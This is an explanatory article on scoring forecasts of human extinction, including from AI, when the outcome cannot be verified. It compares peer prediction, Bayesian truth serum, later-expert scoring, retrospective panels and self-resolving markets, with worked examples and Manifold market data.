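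The editor can do this arithmetic, so reviewers only need to say "publish" or "reject". The first reviewer's score is

−(*a* − *x*)²

where *a* is 25% if they said "publish" and 14% if they said "reject", and *x* is 1 if the second reviewer says "publish" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first reviewer likes the paper and expects the second to be honest. Saying "publish" then has an expected penalty of 0.188, and saying "reject" has one of 0.199. Honesty is slightly better, even though the first reviewer thinks the second will probably disagree.

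An organiser could use the same method to ask whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Worried forecasters could expect a good score for saying yes, although most people would say no. But the editor in the example knew how common good papers were and how often reviewers misjudged them. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for extinction, or how what a forecaster reads should change their estimate of what others think.

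Peer prediction has its own version of the 1% trap. If all reviewers reject every paper without reading it, each gets a penalty of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.13 if they are all honest. No reviewer gains by deviating alone. Forecasters who all said that the risk was below 5% would benefit in the same way.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works without the organiser knowing those background figures. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

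For example, suppose forecasters predict that about 10% of them will put the extinction risk above 5%, and 20% actually do. Those 20% earn a bonus, even though they are in the minority. Worried forecasters can reasonably hope for the bonus, because their own worry is some evidence that their view is more common than people who don't share it think.

The theory requires a large group, a fixed list of answers instead of a slider, and people who would all agree if they had the same information. It also assumes that everyone else is honest. Lehmann notes that real respondents often start from very different views, and that groups can again do at least as well by coordinating on a false answer. Both problems are likely in forecasts of extinction, where forecasters disagree about the basic arguments as well as the latest evidence.

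Zhou and colleagues tried using the serum for long-term forecasts by asking experts about future energy prices in several broad ranges. According to Lehmann, someone who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by at least 51%, would have received a high score, but someone who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative score. A forecaster can't learn much from scores that fall and then rise again as the predicted increase gets larger.

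### Do these methods work?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded in May 2025 that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. Most of the methods are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

When participants do understand the rules, they may exploit them. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game for many rounds and showed them the possible payments. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and were less truthful than a control group on a flat fee. Honest answers took no effort in this game, which favoured the flat fee, and the many rounds gave workers time to learn to coordinate. A panel that answers an extinction question once would have less practice, but it would have a familiar number to coordinate on.

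Other experiments are more encouraging. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to work out which of two boxes of marbles had been chosen. Participants could do unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from that box. Those whose pay depended on other people's answers did more of these tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those whose pay depended on picking the right box. Atanasov and colleagues found that, on questions about rare events, scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast made them more accurate than offering no incentive did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

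*Choice-matching*, a more intuitive method, ties an answer that the organiser can't check to one that they can. An organiser might ask for forecasts of extinction by 2100 and of some AI milestone due next year. Part of each person's reward would depend on how well people with the same extinction forecast predicted the milestone. A pessimist who pretended to be an optimist would then be rewarded partly for the predictions of optimists, whose judgment they didn't trust.

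This works only if participants think the two beliefs go together. In a study in Warsaw, Zawojska and Krawczyk paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25% thought the opposite. Likewise, one forecaster might see fast AI progress as a sign of danger, while another expects it to help prevent pandemics.

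The best-tested approach is to tell people that a scoring system rewards truthful answers, without explaining how it works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, a group asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while a group making real donations gave 44%. A third group was also asked hypothetically, but was told that truthful answers would score best, and said 47%.

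Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and warns that the claim may be false, since honesty earns the highest reward only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Using the method heavily could also lead participants to distrust organisers. It seems especially unsuitable for experienced forecasters, who are used to platforms that publish their scoring formulas and would probably ask to see this one.

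## Can later forecasts or later judges stand in for the outcome?

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts that two groups make at about the same time, so a mistake they share lowers neither group's score. People who judge the question later might notice the mistake. An organiser could therefore score today's forecast against what experts think in five years, what a panel in 2100 thinks the right answer was, or what the last person in a long line of forecasters says.

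### Forecasting a forecast

Suppose an organiser asks forecasters in October 2026 what probability a group of experts will give, in October 2031, to human extinction by 2100. Each forecaster loses points equal to the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their answer and the experts' forecast. They get their scores in five years instead of 73.

On most subjects, a forecaster scored against what experts say in 2031 would do best to give their own probability today. Someone who believes 10% may expect to learn a lot by 2031, but can't expect the news to raise their probability on average, because then they should already believe more than 10%. If they trust the experts to interpret the news well, they should expect the experts to say 10% on average too.

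Using experts' later forecasts in place of the outcome fails for extinction because some of the risk falls before the experts answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction this century at 10%, including 2 percentage points before the experts answer in October 2031. Out of 100 equally likely futures, humanity dies out before that date in 2, dies out later in the century in 8 and survives the century in 90. The experts can answer only in the 98 futures where humanity survives until October 2031, so their forecasts, if correct, average 8/98, or about 8.2%. The forecasts will be higher in futures where the experts have seen alarming events and lower in others.

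If *p* is the chance of extinction by 2100 and *q* the chance of extinction before the check, the survivors' average is

(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

The organiser can pay forecasters only in those same futures, so a forecaster who believes 10% does best to enter 8.2%.

Written as odds, this is the same formula as for a forecaster who values points less after extinction. The survivors' chance of avoiding extinction is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*), so their odds of extinction are (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *p*). If *f* is the share of the risk that falls before the check, then *q* = *fp*, and the survivors' odds are (1 − *f*) times the forecaster's own. The forecaster therefore reports as if *w* were 1 − *f*, which is 0.8 in the example. On jzima's question, all of the risk falls before the payment, so *f* is 1 and *w* is zero.

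The table shows the best report for four beliefs.

| Believed chance of extinction by 2100 | A tenth of the risk falls before the check | A fifth | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

For someone who thinks a 10% risk is spread evenly over the century, about 7% of that risk falls in the first five years, and the best report is 9.4%. The last column describes people who expect that if AI ever kills everyone, it will do so within a few years. These forecasters have the strongest reason to understate the risk under ordinary scoring, and a five-year check helps them least.

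Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser is unlikely ever to score the forecast, as long as there is some chance they will. But that chance has to be the same whatever happens, and for extinction forecasts it is zero if humanity dies out early.

A reader who knows *q* can correct the bias, since *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × the survivors' forecast. But estimating *q* is also an extinction question, and nobody can be rewarded for a correct Yes there either. Still, the resulting error is limited. If forecasters lowered their estimate of *q* from 2% to zero, the reader would calculate *p* as 8.2% instead of 10%.

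#### A chain of forecasts

An organiser could shorten the wait on any long question to five years by asking forecasters in 2026 to predict the forecast of 2031, forecasters in 2031 to predict the forecast of 2036, and so on.

Each step leaves out more of the futures in which humanity goes extinct. If 2 percentage points of a 10% total risk fall in each of the first two periods, the survivors' correct forecast in 2036 averages 6/96, or 6.3%, and the forecasters of 2026 should aim for about that number.

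Rewarding the last group in the chain is a bigger problem. If the organiser scores its members against the outcome, they do best to report zero. The group before them should then predict zero, and so should every earlier group back to 2026. Yes shares on Manifold lose their value in the same way once every trader expects to be unable to sell. Any chain, even the single step from 2026 to 2031, therefore needs a final group that answers honestly without a reward for being right.

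#### Small examples

Some Manifold markets already pay out based on a later opinion. One is on whether the probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI will be above 5% in the next survey of AI experts. It stood at 69% in May 2026, with 49 traders. In the survey, researchers assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The market resolves on the median probability they give the worst outcome.

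That median was 5% in 2023, so Yes requires an increase. The price reflects the chance of an increase but not its size. Traders who expected a median of 6% and traders who expected 20% could both produce a price of 69%. To estimate the expected median, an organiser would need several markets with different thresholds, or one that paid in proportion to the answer.

The later opinion can also change for reasons traders are unlikely to foresee. Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* depended on one person's "P(doom)", their probability that AI will end in catastrophe. That person became more confident that humanity would lose control to an AI, but the P(doom) used for the market fell because of scenarios such as an AI selling humanity to benevolent aliens.

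Another market on Manifold asks what various people's P(doom) will be when Manifold's forecasts put artificial superintelligence, an AI better than any human at every cognitive task, less than a year away. One copy of the page showed 95% for Yudkowsky and 24% for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. If most of the risk comes from such an AI, little of it falls before their estimates are checked, so survivor selection hardly matters. The market would fail if superintelligence arrived without a year's warning.

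Five-year scoring reduces the delay and restores most of the missing reward for Yes forecasts, but its effect on effort depends on what people learn in those five years. A forecaster who finds a new argument in 2026 is rewarded if the experts accept it by 2031, whereas reciprocal scoring gives no reward for an argument the other group hasn't heard. But if the decisive evidence comes only in the months before a disaster, experts in 2031 will know little more than they do today, and forecasters would be predicting changes in opinion. No platform appears to have used five-year scoring at scale for extinction.

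### Asking a panel in 2100

A panel at the end of the century would know far more than the experts of 2031. It would also know that humanity had survived, so the organiser would have to ask it what probability was right given what people knew at the time.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* relies on a poll of later experts. The market's creator promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone else who could reasonably count as an expert how likely it was in 2023 that AI would drive humanity extinct before 2075, or inflict a fate worse than extinction. Humanity includes any non-biological successors that people chose to turn into. If the creator is dead by then, whoever is in charge of resolving the market should follow this plan as closely as possible.

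In a copy from September 2025, the market stood at 38% with 17 traders. Presumably a Yes share pays the percentage that the experts settle on, so a trader who expects them to say 60% can buy Yes at 0.38 mana and expect to collect 0.60. A trader who expects 20% can buy No at 0.62 and expect to collect 0.80. The poll therefore gives pessimists a way to win, whereas only No buyers could ever collect on an ordinary extinction market.

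The pessimist and the optimist would wait 74 years for their profits, which come to about 0.6% a year for the pessimist and 0.3% for the optimist.

The price is well above the 14% on Dillard's market, even though it covers only the years to 2075. This is consistent with people bidding more for Yes when Yes can pay. But the poll also counts fates worse than extinction, and the 17 traders could easily hold different beliefs from Dillard's 814.

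#### Hindsight and survival

One commenter on the market expected the panel's hindsight bias to be "enormous". People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely to turn out that way, so after a safe century, experts may decide the fears of 2023 were silly. A trader who believes the right figure is 30% but expects the panel to say 5% should bet on 5%.

The commenter added that if advanced AI always kills everyone, a panel could exist only in worlds where nobody built such an AI, so the panelists would be ordinary, biased humans, not superintelligences. Someone replied that few people think a safe advanced AI is impossible, and that historians and others have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without enormous hindsight bias.

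Even a panel with no such bias could give an answer that is too low on average, because only survivors can sit on it. Suppose the evidence in 2023 made a 2% risk of extinction from AI and a 50% risk equally likely. The right figure for 2023 was then 26%. By 2100, the experts have worked out which of the two risks was the true one, and they report it.

Suppose the extinction risk was equally likely to be 2% or 50%, which averages to 26%, and a later panel of experts can tell which it was. Humanity survives in 98 of every 100 futures where the risk was 2%, and in 50 of every 100 where it was 50%. So for every 98 panels that say 2%, 50 say 50%, and the average answer is 18%. Humanity is extinct in the futures that would have raised the average to 26%, so they have no panel and no forecasters to collect a reward. Experts who answered strictly from the evidence of 2023 would say 26% in every future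 where humanity survives, but they would have to set aside everything they had learned since.

#### Asking for a distribution

Two Manifold markets are meant to correct for the fact that the panel judging them will have survived. One of them, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* our survival, is a self-described proof of concept for avoiding perverse incentives on questions about human extinction. In 2100, experts will give a *Beta distribution* for the chance, as of 1 January 2024, that humanity would last the century.

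A Beta distribution describes how sure someone is about a probability. Two numbers, alpha and beta, determine its shape, and its average is alpha divided by the sum of alpha and beta. If it describes the chance that a coin lands heads, each head adds one to alpha and each tail adds one to beta. Somebody who knows nothing about the coin might start with 1 and 1, an average of 50%. After one head they have 2 and 1, an average of 67%. Subtracting one from alpha removes the head and returns the average to 50%.

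The markets count the century as one coin toss, with survival as heads, so survival adds one to alpha. One market resolves to the experts' median beta. Its companion, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign to* our survival, resolves to their median alpha minus one.

The size of this correction depends on how sure the experts are, so a single probability wouldn't be enough to calculate it. All three panels below put the risk of extinction at 10%.

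| Panel's alpha | Panel's beta | Risk the panel reports | Risk after removing one survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% | 20% |

The confident panel in the top row would have given nearly the same estimate without knowing that humanity had survived the century. The panel in the bottom row halved its estimate upon learning this, because it knew so little to begin with.

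The correction works if survival is all the experts have learned, but fails when they have learned a great deal more. In the example with risks of 2% and 50%, experts who had worked out the true risk would report a very large alpha and beta, so subtracting one would change almost nothing and the average would stay at 18%.

Taking the medians of alpha and beta separately is another weakness. Suppose three experts report alpha and beta as 9 and 1, 90 and 10, and 4 and 6. The first two think the risk was 10%, and the third thinks it was 60%. The median alpha is 9 and the median beta is 6. Subtracting 1 from the median alpha gives 8, so the markets would resolve to 8 and 6, a risk of 43%. If each expert made that subtraction first, the median risk would be 11%.

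By May 2026 three people had traded the beta market, which stood at 2.2. The risk this implies depends on alpha, and would be about 10% if alpha were 20 and 50% if alpha were 2.2.

Neither the poll nor the distribution shortens the wait, so neither encourages forecasters to put in more effort. The poll and the beta market had attracted at most 20 traders in total, and no larger platform seems to have tried a panel of this kind.

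### Self-resolving markets

A market can avoid both the wait and the survivor selection if its judge is chosen within days. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposed a market that pays most participants according to the last participant's forecast.

Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what they know themselves, and enters a probability once. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed chance, such as 1%. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a participant moved the market from *a* to *b*, and the final forecast is *r*, their score is

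*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 1% to 5% gains 0.12 if the final forecast is 10% and loses 0.02 if it is 1%. Whatever the earlier forecast was, they do best by changing it to the final forecast they expect.

The last person has great power over everyone else's score. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that considers borrowing the design, explains that the random closing time prevents them from abusing that power, because they don't know they are last until it is too late.

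Participants who forecast shortly before the end could still gain by misleading the final forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last *k* participants a flat fee. Everyone else has roughly *k* or more people between their own forecast and the final one, whose information should outweigh any attempt to mislead.

#### What the theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough *k*, a participant who expects all the others to be honest does strictly best to be honest too. The proof makes five assumptions:

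- Everyone updates their beliefs perfectly, cares only about the average payment, and knows that the others do the same.
- Everyone started from the same beliefs before receiving private information, and knows this too.
- Different private information always leads to a different forecast, so later participants can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing about another's.
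- Everyone's information is worth at least a certain minimum, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

People start with very different beliefs about extinction. *Carroll Mechanisms* warns that two such groups might dismiss each other as fools and push the market back and forth. Suppose half the participants always say 1% and the other half always say 20%. The final forecast is equally likely to be either, so a participant who cares only about the score should enter 10.5%, even though nobody believes that number.

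Independence is just as doubtful, because most people who forecast extinction have read the same few arguments. Even if their evidence were independent, weak evidence would require a very long line of forecasters. Suppose each participant has a clue that points to extinction 60% of the time if extinction is coming, and 40% of the time if it isn't. To guarantee that a false report shifts the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point, a formula in Srinivasan and colleagues requires about 150 people between the participant and the final forecaster. If the clue is right 55% of the time, the number is about 460. These are upper limits, so fewer people may be enough. But many forecasters put the probability of extinction at 1%, and a one-point shift is as large as that forecast.

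The design handles lazy agreement better than reciprocal scoring does. If everyone repeats 1%, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone who is scored gets zero. Under reciprocal scoring, they would all collect the full prize. But a forecaster who departs from the agreement alone still loses. Someone who raises the forecast from 1% to 10% loses 0.07 if everyone else keeps returning to 1%.

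#### Effort and explanations

The theorem assumes that everyone already has their information. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of acquiring it to future work, although that effort is most of the difficulty in forecasting extinction.

Rewarding people for agreement can make them hide what they know, as with the Iberian lynx. It can also discourage work, as Kong and Schoenebeck explain in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018). Student graders who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may check only the grammar, because they agree about grammar more than about ideas. Similarly, people forecasting extinction might just look up the figure on Metaculus.

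Their remedy is to ask people for both their own answer and the answer they think less informed people would give, and to pay more for the better information. This relies on experts knowing what non-experts think. A careful grader, for example, can usually guess the mark that someone who only glanced at the grammar would give. Superforecasters and AI researchers can describe each other's views on extinction quite well, but each group may believe it is the better informed one.

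Sharing reasons as well as numbers may help. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective intelligence in science*, propose a play-money market with a chat, in which everyone starts with the same amount. When trading ends, the market is settled by a random draw, with the probability of Yes equal to the final price. If the market closed at 10%, Yes holders would have a 10% chance of being paid, even though extinction had not happened. Someone with a new argument could buy shares, post the argument and profit if it convinced the others.

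They illustrate the value of the chat with an example in which three explanations are equally likely. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so together they could prove the first. Each expert starts by giving the first explanation a 50% probability. If they exchange only probabilities, they may end at 50%, 69% or 100%, depending on how much they think their evidence overlaps. If they exchange the evidence, they reach 100%. Forecasters of extinction have the same difficulty. If one person says 5% because of engineered pandemics and another says 5% because of AI, a third who sees only the two numbers can't tell whether the total should be 5% or nearly 10%.

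Osipov and Osipov also describe an experiment in which traders had to find the order in which three genes activate one another. When each trader had private clues and saw only prices, the market failed to combine the clues in half the cases. When all the clues were public, the final price was right every time. This supports the chat, but nobody has tested the whole proposal. A trader would also earn as much from a persuasive false argument as from a true one if the false argument held up until the market closed.

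#### Tests with urns

Experiments on simpler self-resolving markets have had mixed results. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams's *Self-resolving Information Markets* gives theoretical reasons to expect traders to answer the question as asked, since they would have little else to coordinate on. This is more plausible for a new question than for extinction, where traders already have 1% in mind and could coordinate on that.

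Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a later randomised trial in which people estimated the share of black balls in an urn. They saw their own draws from the urn and a shared market price, and traded with play money. Some markets paid according to the true share, and others closed at a random moment and paid the closing price. Both kinds were about equally accurate.

According to Lehmann, very few participants passed the comprehension check, so most may not have noticed that the two markets paid differently. The exercise took about ten minutes. The few balls each participant saw also gave them more direct evidence than anyone has about extinction.

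Slamka and colleagues had earlier compared an ordinary market with three whose payouts did not depend on the outcome. In one, a share's payout was its price at a random closing time. In another it was the price at a fixed closing time, and in the third it was the average price over all trades. The three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market. But the study had only 78 participants, and on yes/no questions none of the three did better than chance.

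These experiments used ordinary trading, without the sequence of forecasters and flat fees that the theorem requires. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their design the most important next step. No forecasting platform appears to have adopted it, for extinction or any other question.

Psychologists bet on which published findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments. The repeats took much longer than planned, so the organisers settled the market on its own final prices, and none of the psychologists objected. The market's predictions later proved correct for about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real results to decide who won, and traders betting on extinction could not expect that.
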